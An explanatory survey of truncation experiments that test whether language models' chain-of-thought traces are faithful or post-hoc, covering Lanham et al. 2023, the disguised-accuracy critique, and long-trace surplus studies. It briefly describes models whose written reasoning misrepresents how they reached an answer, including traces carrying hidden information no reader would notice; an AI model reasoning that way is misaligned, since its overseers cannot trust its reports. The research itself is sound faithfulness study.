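# Forced early answers and truncation curves in the reasoning traces of language models

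## How a forced early answer is obtained and a truncation curve is drawn

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a question that takes some working out, most current models write out reasoning before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and can be anywhere from four sentences to tens of thousands of tokens long. The model's answer may be fixed before the first sentence of the trace, even though the trace reads like the working that led to it. This is known in this literature as precommitment, and the trace is then post-hoc reasoning, meaning text written after the conclusion was reached.

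Researchers obtain a forced early answer by cutting a reasoning trace partway through and making the model answer immediately. They then check whether this answer matches the full-trace answer, which the model gives after all of its reasoning. They repeat this at successive points in many traces and plot the share of matches against how much of the trace they kept. This plot is called a truncation curve. The test goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Later groups have changed nearly every detail of it, so curves from different papers often plot different quantities.

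### The models

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, then train it further to make it useful. Truncation studies mostly group models by this further training. The grouping here follows *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025).

An instruction-tuned model has learned to follow instructions from example responses and human feedback. Its training may use that feedback in reinforcement learning, but this rewards responses that people like and does little to encourage long reasoning. Such a model reasons step by step when the prompt asks for it, usually briefly. Several of these studies use Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of this type.

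Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, such as QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, go through a further round of training on problems with checkable answers, in which developers reward attempts that reach the correct answer. After this training, the models write long traces by default, inside a marked-off thinking block that comes before the answer.

A distilled reasoning model learns to produce long traces by training to reproduce the traces and answers of a stronger reasoning model. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained this way on DeepSeek-R1's output, so its traces resemble DeepSeek-R1's, although it was never trained with the rewards used for DeepSeek-R1.

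### From trace to forced answer

For example, a model asked to multiply 17 by 24 might write a three-sentence trace: "17 times 20 is 340. 17 times 4 is 68. Together they make 408." The experimenter saves the trace and the answer that followed it, then sends the model four queries. Each contains the original question and the first zero, one, two or three sentences of the trace, followed by a demand for the answer. The query with no trace sentences gives the no-reasoning answer, which is the left end of the curve.

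The first step is to choose where to cut the trace. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cuts after every sentence. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cut at double line breaks, which they had to prompt the models to insert. For long traces, cutting at fixed token intervals takes less compute. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) cuts every 512 tokens, and *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) cuts every 2,048.

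If the experimenter only cuts the trace, the model will usually keep reasoning. To force an answer, the experimenter adds the marker that normally ends the thinking block, followed by an answer cue. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and an opened LaTeX answer box, which left the model little to generate except the contents of the box. Datta and colleagues fitted the cue to the task. For multiple choice, they used a line of structured data that stopped just before the option letter, and for a task about choosing software tools, they used a tool call that stopped just before the tool's name. Instruction-tuned models often have no thinking block to close, in which case the experimenter adds only the cue.

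The model then completes the answer, either greedily (always taking the most probable token) or by sampling. Experimenters keep this completion short because a model given more tokens may finish the calculation, so that its "early" answer comes from uncounted reasoning. Zhou and colleagues allowed 48 tokens. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, allowed 16 at intermediate cuts and discarded any reply that went back to reasoning before answering. The original trace stays unchanged, and the next cut starts from it.

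The left end of the curve, where the model is meant to answer without reasoning, needs the most care. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models with their thinking mode switched off still often write out reasoning before the answer, least on yes-or-no questions and most on open-ended ones. Since a model that is only told not to think may still reason, it is safer to use a cue that begins the answer itself.

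A match at the right end of the curve may be copying, because the last sentence of a trace often states the answer (in the toy case it contains 408). Dalton left out the final span for this reason, and the resulting curves end somewhat below 100% accuracy even though every plotted trace had ended correctly.

Zhou and colleagues tested some of these choices on small distilled models. Greedy and sampled answers differed in accuracy by 0.7 points, which is within noise. Forced answers and answers that cut-off traces gave without the forcing text agreed on being right or wrong in 85.7% of cases. They take this to mean that the wording matters little. That seems a bit generous, because one disagreement in seven is a lot when the event under study, a correct early answer that the model later loses, happens in about 3% of traces. The spacing of the cuts had a slight effect. On 240 traces, they counted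 5 such losses with cuts every 1,024 or 512 tokens and 7 with cuts every 256.

### Agreement, accuracy and probability

Tasks that aren't multiple choice need a rule for when two answers count as the same. Scalena and colleagues used a checker that treats 3/2 and 1.5 as equal. In one of Datta and colleagues' tasks, the answer was a search query, and they counted two queries as equal when their semantic similarity score was at least 0.9.

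Each forced answer is compared with the model's own full-trace answer, whether or not that answer is correct, and the curve plots how often the two agree. Many papers instead plot accuracy, the share of forced answers that are correct. A model that gives the same wrong option at every cut has 100% agreement and 0% accuracy. An agreement curve must also end at 100%, apart from noise in the final query, while an accuracy curve ends at the model's full-trace accuracy. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), some answers that were wrong after the full trace became correct when the trace was cut short. Each of these counts as a gain for the shorter trace on an accuracy curve but as a mismatch on an agreement curve.

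Accuracy is the natural measure for someone who wants to save tokens. Agreement is a better measure of whether an answer was already settled, because wrong answers can be settled too, and they seem to settle in much the same way as right ones. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability that a vision-language model assigned to its eventual answer on mathematical questions with pictures. That probability rose at a similar rate whether the answer was correct or not. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) sampled eight forced answers at each cut and measured how much they varied. The variation shrank along the trace and was small at the end for both correct and incorrect answers.

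Researchers must also choose whether to record the model's most probable answer or the probability of one particular answer. Suppose a question has four options and the model ends on C. With no reasoning, C has a probability of 30% and the others have about 23% each; by the end, C has 95%. C is the most probable answer throughout, so a record of whether the most probable answer matches the final one stays flat, even though the trace has turned something close to a guess into near certainty. Conversely, if C rises from 49% to 51% against a single rival, the record changes from mismatch to match although the probabilities have barely moved. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tracked the probability of the final answer for this reason, and in QwQ-32B they found sizeable shifts in that probability even when the most probable answer never changed.

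The probability of an answer's first token is easy to read off, but different answers can share that token. If the full-trace answer is 49 and the model writes it as 4 followed by 9, a model about to answer 420 will also give a high probability to 4. Scalena and colleagues discarded traces in which this happened, around 9% on average and more than half for one model on one set of competition problems. Repeated sampling avoids this problem but requires generating more text. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) draws five short forced answers every 30 tokens and records the fraction that match, which gives even a single trace a graded curve, in steps of 0.2.

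### Five traces worked through

Suppose an experimenter cuts each of five traces at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its length. F marks a forced answer that matches the full-trace answer and x marks one that does not.

| Trace | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | First match | Stable point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | F | F | F | F | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | F | F | F | F | F | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | x | x | F | F | F | 50% | 50% |
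| 4 | x | F | x | F | F | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | x | x | x | x | F | 100% | 100% |
| **Agreement** | 40% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 100% | | |
| **Already stable** | 40% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | | |

The agreement row is the truncation curve. A common one-number summary is the area over it, which Lanham and colleagues used to compare tasks. By the trapezoid rule, the area under the curve is the spacing of the cuts times the sum of the heights, with the two end heights halved:

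0.25 × (0.40/2 + 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 1.00/2) = 0.675

The area over the curve is 1 − 0.675 = 0.325. An area of zero would mean that every forced answer matched the final answer from the start. The largest possible area on this grid is 0.875 rather than 1, because the last point is always 100%. Chance agreement also lowers the area on a multiple-choice test, since a model that picks at random among four options will match its own later answer a quarter of the time.

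Curves with different shapes can also have the same area over them. A curve of 80, 60, 60, 60 and 100% has the same area over it, 0.325, although it starts high, falls and then recovers.

In trace 4, the forced answer matches the final answer at 25%, differs at 50%, and matches again from 75% onward. The estimate of when the model decided therefore depends on the measure used. It is 25% by the first match and 75% by the stable point, which is the earliest cut after which the forced answer never changes again. Across the five traces, the first match averages 35% and the stable point 45%.

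Real traces have many stretches like this. On multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues counted an average of 3.59 changes of forced answer per trace in the model Qwen3-4B. Most of these changes soon reversed. When they accepted a new answer only after it had held for several sentences in a row, the average dropped to 0.61. On a coarse grid, this kind of smoothing can cause long delays. Requiring two matching cuts in a row would remove the stray match in trace 4, but it would also delay the trace's final answer from 75% to 100%.

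The choice of definition can reverse the impression a result gives. Dalton had three training stages of one 7-billion-parameter model answer addition problems from partial traces, including traces written at the other stages. Many of the answers were already correct before any reasoning. Yet halfway through the trace, the share of answers that were correct and stayed correct at every later cut was at most 18.8%, whichever stage wrote the trace and whichever answered from it. Lorup instead measured stability against the full-trace answer, testing the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B on harder and more varied problems, and found that half the traces were stable within the first 36% of their length. The tasks and models differ too much for the two numbers to contradict each other, and both numbers are hard to interpret without their definitions.

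The stable point can be identified only in hindsight. At the 25% cut in trace 4, nothing shows that the match is temporary. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) simulated stopping at the first run of three confident forced answers that agreed. The answers at those points were correct 50.5% of the time, against 90.7% when the same traces ran to completion, so the early answer often differed from the final one. The spacing of the cuts also makes the stable point imprecise. Trace 3 might have settled anywhere from 26% to 50%, and a brief flip at 60% would have gone unseen.

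### The shapes, and what averaging does to them

Truncation curves come in a few shapes. In a high and flat curve, most forced answers match the final answer even with no reasoning, and they continue to match at later cuts. A gradual curve rises a little at each cut. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a gradual curve that measures accuracy instead of matching. Small instruction-tuned models solving grade-school word problems rarely gave a correct forced answer after one step, but did so more often with each further step. A late-jump curve stays low for most of the trace and rises sharply near the end. Lewis-Lim and colleagues often saw this shape in distilled models, frequently with the jump at the last step.

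The U-shaped curve is unusual and came from Dalton's addition problems. Accuracy was often high before any reasoning, fell sharply after the first few steps, and recovered near the end. Dalton's explanation is that a half-finished calculation can pull the output towards an intermediate quantity while the information needed for the final answer is still inside the model. The dip therefore doesn't show that the model lost an answer it had. In the toy multiplication, for example, a model interrupted just after "17 times 20 is 340" may well answer 340, because the text has just reached that number.

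These curves are averages over traces, and an average can have a shape that no single trace has. For example, ten traces might each be cut at every tenth of their length. The first trace switches to its final answer at 10% and keeps it, the second does so at 20%, and so on up to 100%. Agreement then rises in a straight line from 10% at the first cut to 100% at the last. The curve looks like a steady gain in certainty, even though each trace goes from mismatch to match in a single step.

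The five-trace example has the same ambiguity. If we replace traces 3 and 4 with xFFFF and xxxFF, the agreement row, and therefore the curve, is still 40, 60, 60, 80 and 100%, but now no trace departs from the final answer after matching it.

Psychologists encountered this problem decades ago with learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recalls psychologist William Estes's early warning that a mean curve could arise from an infinite variety of individual curves, and applies it to people and animals who discover a rule suddenly but at different times. *Slow or sudden*, a neuroscience review, likewise argues that group averages obscure how quickly many animals go from naive to expert.

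For language models, part of the smoothness is guaranteed mathematically, at least for a curve closely related to the truncation curve. This curve uses free continuations, in which the model carries on reasoning from the cut until it answers by itself, and the experimenter records how often repeated continuations end correctly. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, prove that this success rate, averaged over traces that ended correctly, never falls from one token to the next. For example, suppose every trace starts with a 50% chance of success, and by the midpoint half have a 90% chance and half have 10%. The average over all traces is still 50%. But nine in ten of the eventual successes come from the better half, so the midpoint average among successes is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82%. In general, the average among successes is E[V²]/E[V], where V is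 the chance of success at the cut. E[V] stays the same along the trace, while E[V²] rises or stays the same as the chances spread out towards 0 and 1.

So the average for free continuations is guaranteed in advance to rise. On competition mathematics, though, between 15% and 45% of individual correct traces rose monotonically, depending on the model, and the rest had sharp drops or long flat stretches. The guarantee does not apply to forced answers, whose average accuracy can fall, as the U-shaped curves show.

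Again using free continuations, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, classified each trace separately, which avoided blending different patterns into one averaged curve. Among Qwen3-1.7B's thinking-mode traces that ended in a wrong answer, 59% moved towards that answer gradually, 24% moved mostly in one step, and 12.4% favoured it from the beginning.

The choice of horizontal axis can also distort an average. Most studies rescale each trace to run from 0 to 100%, so the middle of a 300-token trace is averaged with the middle of a 20,000-token one. Counting in absolute tokens avoids this, but traces then drop out of the average as they finish, and traces on easy problems tend to finish first. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on competition-style mathematics. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the traces still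 running fell by 8.3 points. The forced answers of traces that kept going improved by 8.5 points, but the loss of finished traces, which were disproportionately correct, lowered the average by 16.8 points.

One remedy is to look for the jump in each trace before averaging. Scalena and colleagues did this with 3,119 mathematics traces from the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, and found that the largest rise in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. That is good evidence of sudden changes in those traces. But they had first removed every trace where the model's answer without reasoning was already correct, and every trace where confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5 from start to finish. These filters excluded traces with correct answers whose confidence was high and flat throughout.

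## The first truncation experiments and the dispute over their measure

By 2023 many researchers hoped that a model's written reasoning would let people check why it gave an answer. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at the AI company Anthropic, could not observe that process directly, so they designed several tests, each meant to rule out one way in which a trace could be unfaithful. Truncation was their main test for post-hoc reasoning.

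The first truncation experiments used a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be a helpful assistant. The researchers gave it eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six. After each cut, they asked the model for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability of each option letter.

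| Task | Questions | Area over the curve, truncation | Area over the curve, inserted mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% | +15.3 |
| LogiQA | Logic from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% | +1.0 |
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% | +3.8 |
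| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% | +0.8 |

Reasoning changed the same model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks. On AQuA, forced answers seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences of the reasoning.

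The area was mostly not largest on the tasks where reasoning improved accuracy the most. LogiQA had the second-largest area but gained only one point, and HellaSwag had a larger area than four tasks that gained accuracy, even though reasoning made its answers worse. The two measures differ because the area includes every change of answer, while the accuracy gain is the number of answers corrected minus the number spoiled. If reasoning corrects 15 answers in 100 and spoils 14, 29 answers change but accuracy rises by only one point.

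The figures in the table give a correlation of about 0.7 between area and gain, but without AQuA it is about −0.1. The area correlates much more strongly with how well the model did without reasoning, at about −0.94. Lanham and colleagues suggested that the model may have relied more on its trace in AQuA and LogiQA because it couldn't do these tasks well unaided. This explanation is sensible, but it also means that the area could mostly measure how hard the questions were for the model.

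### Inserted mistakes

Because a capable model may be able to fill in the text that truncation removes, Lanham and colleagues also tested the effect of inserting false text. A model without the human-feedback training rewrote one sentence of a trace to contain an error, and the assistant model continued reasoning from there before answering. In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the rewritten sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and picked 4.67%.

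The tasks ranked in almost the same order as under truncation. Every area was larger, but some of the increase may come from resampling the rest of the trace, since a model can reach different answers from the same starting point even without a mistake. Two further tests suggested that the content of the traces mattered where reasoning helped. Replacing a trace with a string of dots gave no gain in accuracy, and paraphrasing it left accuracy about the same.

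The truncation and inserted-mistakes tests did not always agree. In a companion paper, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran both tests on 1,200 questions from four tasks, using a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. With ordinary reasoning, the area over the truncation curve was 10.8 out of 100 and the mistakes score was 9.6. When the model wrote its reasoning as a list of subquestions and answers, the truncation score rose only to 11.7, but the mistakes score tripled to 28.7. The model could do without the rest of its reasoning about as well as before, yet errors in that reasoning misled it far more often. A flat truncation curve is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores its trace.

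The truncation score rose to 20.5 and the inserted-mistakes score to 33.6 when the model had to answer each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.8%. The format of a trace can evidently change the area a lot even when the model and the questions stay the same.

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found another disagreement between the tests when four instruction-tuned models answered the same questions in eight languages. On factual questions, swapping one word of the trace for its antonym changed the answer's probability in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language with little training text. This fits the idea that models rely on their reasoning when they cannot recall the answer. But the effect of keeping only the first third of the trace was not reliably larger in languages with less training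 text, and on reasoning questions it was smaller in those languages. The Yoruba figures need caution because only 35% of the models' outputs in that language were usable, compared with 97% in English.

### Model size

The 2023 paper's best-known result, on model size, rests on a simpler measure than full truncation curves. To save compute, Lanham and colleagues compared only the model's answer without any reasoning and its answer after the full trace. They justified this by noting that the comparison ranked the eight tasks much as the full curves did. They then applied it to a series of Anthropic assistant models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters.

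On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On six, it changed the 13-billion model's answers more often than those of any other size. The share of unchanged answers formed a V when plotted against model size, with its lowest point at 13 billion parameters. Lanham and colleagues attributed the rise above 13 billion to larger models being able to predict the answer without reasoning. They suspected that the models below 13 billion were too weak to make use of reasoning, since these gained little or no accuracy from it.

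The researchers also gave the models addition problems, whose difficulty they could control, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each. The models answered with a number instead of choosing an option letter. Larger models more often gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and every model did so more often on easier sums. The researchers concluded that only models of a certain capability on a task, and no higher, seem to produce faithful reasoning.

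If cutting the reasoning short doesn't change the answer, that alone doesn't show that the reasoning is unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues wrote that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning which is not post-hoc can still be unfaithful. For example, a model might work out an easy answer internally and then describe accurately how it did so. Another might depend on its trace because the wording carries hidden information that no reader would notice. Lanham and colleagues made only a modest argument for caring about the difference, which was that a trace that affects the answer has fewer ways to misrepresent it.

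A forum essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, develops the first possibility. It argues that on an easy question, the trace and the answer can both reflect something the model already knows, so changing one need not change the other. If an experimenter inserts a claim that people in France speak Italian and the model still answers that Parisians speak French, the mistakes test counts this as unfaithful, which seems an odd thing to hold against the model. More questions are easy for larger models, so they will score as less faithful even if their traces describe their reasoning just as well.

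### Disguised accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tested whether the size result held outside Anthropic's models. They made the same comparison of answers with and without reasoning, on the same eight tasks, but used three public families of models: the chat versions of Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 with its larger relative FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion), and Pythia models tuned on human preferences (70 million to 2.8 billion).

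Bentham and colleagues replicated part of the pattern. The Pythia models showed a V-shaped curve, and reasoning changed the answers of larger Llama 2 models less often. But with the options in their original order, answers given with and without reasoning agreed more often for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than for the 7-billion one on five tasks, and less often on three, including AQuA. FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend on its own.

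The turning point at 13 billion parameters did not replicate. Pythia's V-shaped curve turned at 1 billion, and in Llama 2 the decline seemed to begin below 7 billion. The turning point also did not shift with difficulty on the addition problems. The 13-billion Llama model changed its answers most on both two-digit and three-digit sums, though with only three model sizes a shift could easily be missed.

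Their main objection concerns the left arm of the V. Small models often favour one option letter whatever the question is. The smallest Pythia model scored 100% on TruthfulQA without reasoning, because the correct answer in that dataset was always A. After Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, it scored 26%. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so the 2023 measure counts this as post-hoc reasoning even though the model's answer doesn't depend on the question.

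To correct for this, they asked each model the same question twice without reasoning, the second time with the options shuffled, and counted how often it chose the same letter. They then divided the original measure by that rate:

normalised agreement = (share of answers unchanged by reasoning) / (share of letters unchanged by shuffling)

With four options, a model that always picks A scores 100/100 = 1, and a model that guesses at random scores 25/25 = 1. A model that always answers correctly also gives the same answer 100% of the time, but shuffling the options leaves the correct one at the same letter only 25% of the time, so it scores 100/25 = 4.

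The correction sharply lowered the small models' scores and made the Pythia V much shallower. Across models and tasks, accuracy accounted for 2.5% of the variation in the original measure (R² = 0.025) and 74% in the normalised one. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the rate at which reasoning changes answers is a poor measure of faithfulness. Taken at face value, the measure would mean that a model's reasoning becomes less trustworthy as the model gets better at the task.

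Some of that 74% is built into the formula because knowing the answers raises the numerator and lowers the denominator, as the three toy models show. But the link was even closer in a second version of the test that avoids the division, where accuracy accounted for 86% of the variation. In that version, Bentham and colleagues showed the models the options in one order without reasoning and in another order with it, then compared the content of the answers instead of the letters. On ARC Challenge, the smallest Pythia model's agreement dropped from 99.8% to 23%, about what guessing would give, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's only dropped from 76.8% to 75.2%. This version's weakness is that it changes the order of the options and adds the reasoning at the same time.

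High accuracy limits how often reasoning can change a model's answer, because each question has only one correct answer and a model that is right both with and without reasoning must give the same answer both times. If its accuracy is *a* without reasoning and *b* with it, the two answers must match on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of the questions. For ARC Easy in the 2023 study, that is 0.96 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.92, so reasoning could have changed at most 8% of the answers. On OpenBookQA, reasoning could have changed up to 34% of the answers but changed fewer than 10%, so this limit does not fully explain the low figure there.

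### What is left of the 2023 result

The differences between tasks are still a valid description of that model. Bentham and colleagues did not rerun the full truncation curves. A preference for one letter would have made AQuA's area smaller, so it cannot explain why that area was so large. The finding that false statements in a trace can change the answer also remains valid.

The finding about model size holds in a narrower form: as models improve at a task, written reasoning changes fewer of their answers on it. The addition problems, which have no option letters, support this. The left arm of the V is doubtful, because the smallest Anthropic models may have had the same letter preferences as Pythia, though outsiders couldn't test them. It does not follow that larger models reason less faithfully. In the slides for their paper, Bentham and colleagues leave open whether large models' traces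 are less faithful or whether these methods just cannot detect evidence of faithfulness in them.

Researchers nonetheless kept using truncation to score faithfulness. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) makes only one cut, removing a third of the trace, and measures how much the prediction changes. *CASE* (2026) still cuts the trace after every sentence and treats a model's inability to answer early as a sign of faithfulness.

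Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, checked scores of this kind against human judgements of 633 traces from two small instruction-tuned models. They report how often a score ranks a faithful trace above an unfaithful one, where guessing gives 0.5. A score based on how much the forced answer shifts from one cut to the next got 0.374, and one based on removing one step at a time got 0.349, both worse than guessing. Assuming that traces with wrong answers were unfaithful gave 0.696.

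The proposed explanation for the reversal is that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, whereas an answer that rests on a rationalisation may change. This is plausible, but the human annotators could not see the models' internal computation either. The result therefore shows that the scores differ from careful readers' judgments, but not which are correct.

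### From four sentences to thousands of tokens

These disputes began over traces no longer than a short paragraph. Reasoning models then made traces of thousands of tokens common, which changed both the experiment and what a match could mean. A four-sentence trace needs five queries, while a trace of 20,480 tokens cut every 512 tokens needs 41, most of them including thousands of tokens of earlier reasoning.

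The 2023 shortcut is also harder to defend for long traces. Under the trapezoid rule, the no-reasoning answer has an eighth of the weight in a four-step curve but only an eightieth in a forty-step curve. The curves for two long traces can start at the same point and differ almost everywhere else.

An early match also leaves far more text to explain in a longer trace. If a four-sentence trace settles on its answer at the midpoint, two sentences remain, and the last may just state the answer. A 10,000-token trace that settles at its midpoint has 5,000 tokens left, in which the model may check its work, try a second method or go back over a mistake it has already corrected. The question of whether this remaining text is useful hardly arose for the assistant model of 2023, but such text now accounts for a large part of the cost of running a reasoning model.

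Length seems to make faithfulness harder to measure by other methods as well. For *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) built tasks in which a model's output reveals which intermediate steps it must have computed, and used them to label 3,066 traces from ten models. Most of the established metrics they tested did about as well as guessing, and the metrics did worse on longer traces.

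## The case that the answer is settled early and later reasoning is surplus

Many researchers who have run truncation experiments on long traces conclude that the model's answer stops changing well before the trace ends, and that the text after that point adds nothing to it. This surplus claim is weaker than precommitment because it allows that the earlier part of the trace may have produced the answer. Most of the experiments support the surplus claim, while the evidence for precommitment comes mainly from certain kinds of task.

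### Answers that never change

Datta and colleagues make this case most boldly. They collected traces from several Qwen3 models and from gpt-oss-20b on four tasks: answering 1,000 multiple-choice questions, solving 500 mathematics questions with short numeric answers, writing search queries for 1,000 questions, and picking one software tool from a list for each of 1,000 requests. They forced an answer after every sentence of each trace to get a sequence A₀, A₁, ..., Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer without reasoning and Aₙ is the forced answer after the last sentence.

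Their last-switch index marks the final change in this sequence:

t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁

If the answer never changes, t* is −1. Suppose the forced answers A₀ to A₆ for a six-sentence trace are B, B, C, B, D, D, D. The last change comes between A₃ and A₄, so t* is 3 and the stable point is the cut after the fourth sentence. The fifth and sixth sentences count as surplus.

To remove brief changes like the C in this example, they apply the smoothing mentioned earlier. They call it hold-for-k because a new answer must appear at k cuts in a row before it counts. With k = 3, the C disappears and D counts only from A₆, which leaves one change instead of three.

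This smoothing is reasonable, but it can miss a change of answer near the end of a trace. If the example had stopped one sentence sooner, D would have appeared only twice, the smoothed sequence would have been B throughout, and the trace would have been counted as one whose answer never changed.

In the main result from Datta and colleagues, Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of queries, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens on average after the last change. They conclude that in most cases the model's answer is fixed from the earliest stages of generation.

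Both numbers are averages over four very different tasks. The table gives the share of traces in which the smoothed answer never changed from the no-reasoning answer.

| Model | Multiple choice | Numeric | Search query | Tool selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.0% | 23.5% | 63.0% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2% | 24.8% | 74.5% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3% | 27.3% | 79.8% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.1% | 37.5% | 80.2% | 100% |
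| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 63.6% | 14.6% | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 60.8% | 13.3% | 99.6% | 97.1% |

Qwen3-4B changed its choice of tool on about 1% of tool-selection queries and changed its answer on 76% of numeric questions. The 32% average therefore depends on how many questions of each kind were included. Pooling all 3,500 traces gives about 31%, while giving each task equal weight gives 37%. Without smoothing, the same two calculations give 37% and 43%.

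Some of the stability in the table also comes from the smoothing. For gpt-oss-20b at high effort, smoothing the answers raises the share of search-query traces without a change from 74.7% to 97.3%. These traces are short, at very roughly 200 tokens where the answer did change, so a new query had few sentences over which to persist. Smoothing changes the numeric and tool-selection figures much less.

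The 760-token average also needs care, because it seems to cover only traces in which the answer changed at least once. Every token in a trace that never switched would count as surplus, so including those traces would bring the surplus share for tool selection close to 100%, but Datta and colleagues report 57%. For tool selection in Qwen3-4B, only about 12 traces out of 1,000 switched. The average also seems to weight the four tasks equally, since equal weighting gives 756 tokens. If so, about a dozen traces account for a quarter of the weight in the headline figure.

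Leaving out the traces whose answer never changed also understates the surplus, so counting them strengthens the case. Among Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice traces, 58.6% never changed answer even before smoothing, and in the rest, 36% of the tokens came after the last change. If traces in both groups had the same average length, about 73% of all tokens on that task would come after the answer had stopped changing. The same calculation gives 54% for numeric questions.

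These results are good evidence for precommitment on tool selection, at least in the sense that the answer forced before the trace almost always matches the final answer. This is probably because the user's request makes the right tool fairly obvious. The results are poor evidence for precommitment on mathematics, since Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 60 points on the numeric task when it answered without reasoning, compared with about 15 points on multiple choice.

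Answers can settle early on harder benchmarks too. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the forced answer never changed in 39.2% of traces, even without smoothing. Only 5.2% of the answers were correct, so at least 34% of all traces kept one wrong answer from beginning to end. The forced answer also never changed in 35.5% of traces on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and in 27.2% of traces on problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

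The AIME traces supported the view least. Only 16% of their tokens came after the last change in the answer, or 33% with smoothing. Datta and colleagues report a surplus of 32% to 67% across the three benchmarks, which is the range with smoothing. Without smoothing, the range is 16% to 50%.

### How much of a trace is left over

Other groups find a large surplus with different models and methods. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) defines a trace's answer convergence ratio as its stable point expressed as a fraction of its sentences. A ten-sentence trace that settles on its final answer at the seventh sentence has a ratio of 0.7.

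Their abstract states that on mathematics, models typically converge after 60% of the reasoning steps, so 40% would be surplus. In the paper's distributions for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, however, the most common ratio was around 0.8 on both GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition-style problems), and near 0.9 on GPQA-Diamond and the 2024 AIME. An average of 0.6 is compatible with a peak at 0.8 if enough traces settle very early, but in the most typical mathematics traces, only about the last fifth of the sentences came after the stable point. The abstract of Liu and Wang's conference version no longer includes the 60% figure.

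On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, the ratio instead peaked near zero, which means the forced answer had often settled after almost no reasoning. The model's accuracy on these questions was only 35%, so many of the answers that settled this early must again have been wrong.

Liu and Wang also describe traces on these questions in which the model reasoned for too long and ended up with a worse answer. Asked who voices Nala in *The Lion King*, the model considered the right name, Moira Kelly, then dismissed it and ended on Julie Kavner. They treat this as unnecessary reasoning, but the later text replaced a correct candidate with a wrong one, so it was not surplus in the sense of leaving the answer unchanged. A count of the tokens after the right answer first appears would mix reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged with reasoning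 that makes it wrong.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five reasoning models, between 41% and 52% of reasoning tokens come after the model has reached its final answer. If "reached" means the first time the model's answer matches its final one, as the wording suggests, the count includes any stretches in which the model left that answer and came back to it. Min and colleagues also warn that an answer can be ready while the model is still exploring alternatives or correcting itself.

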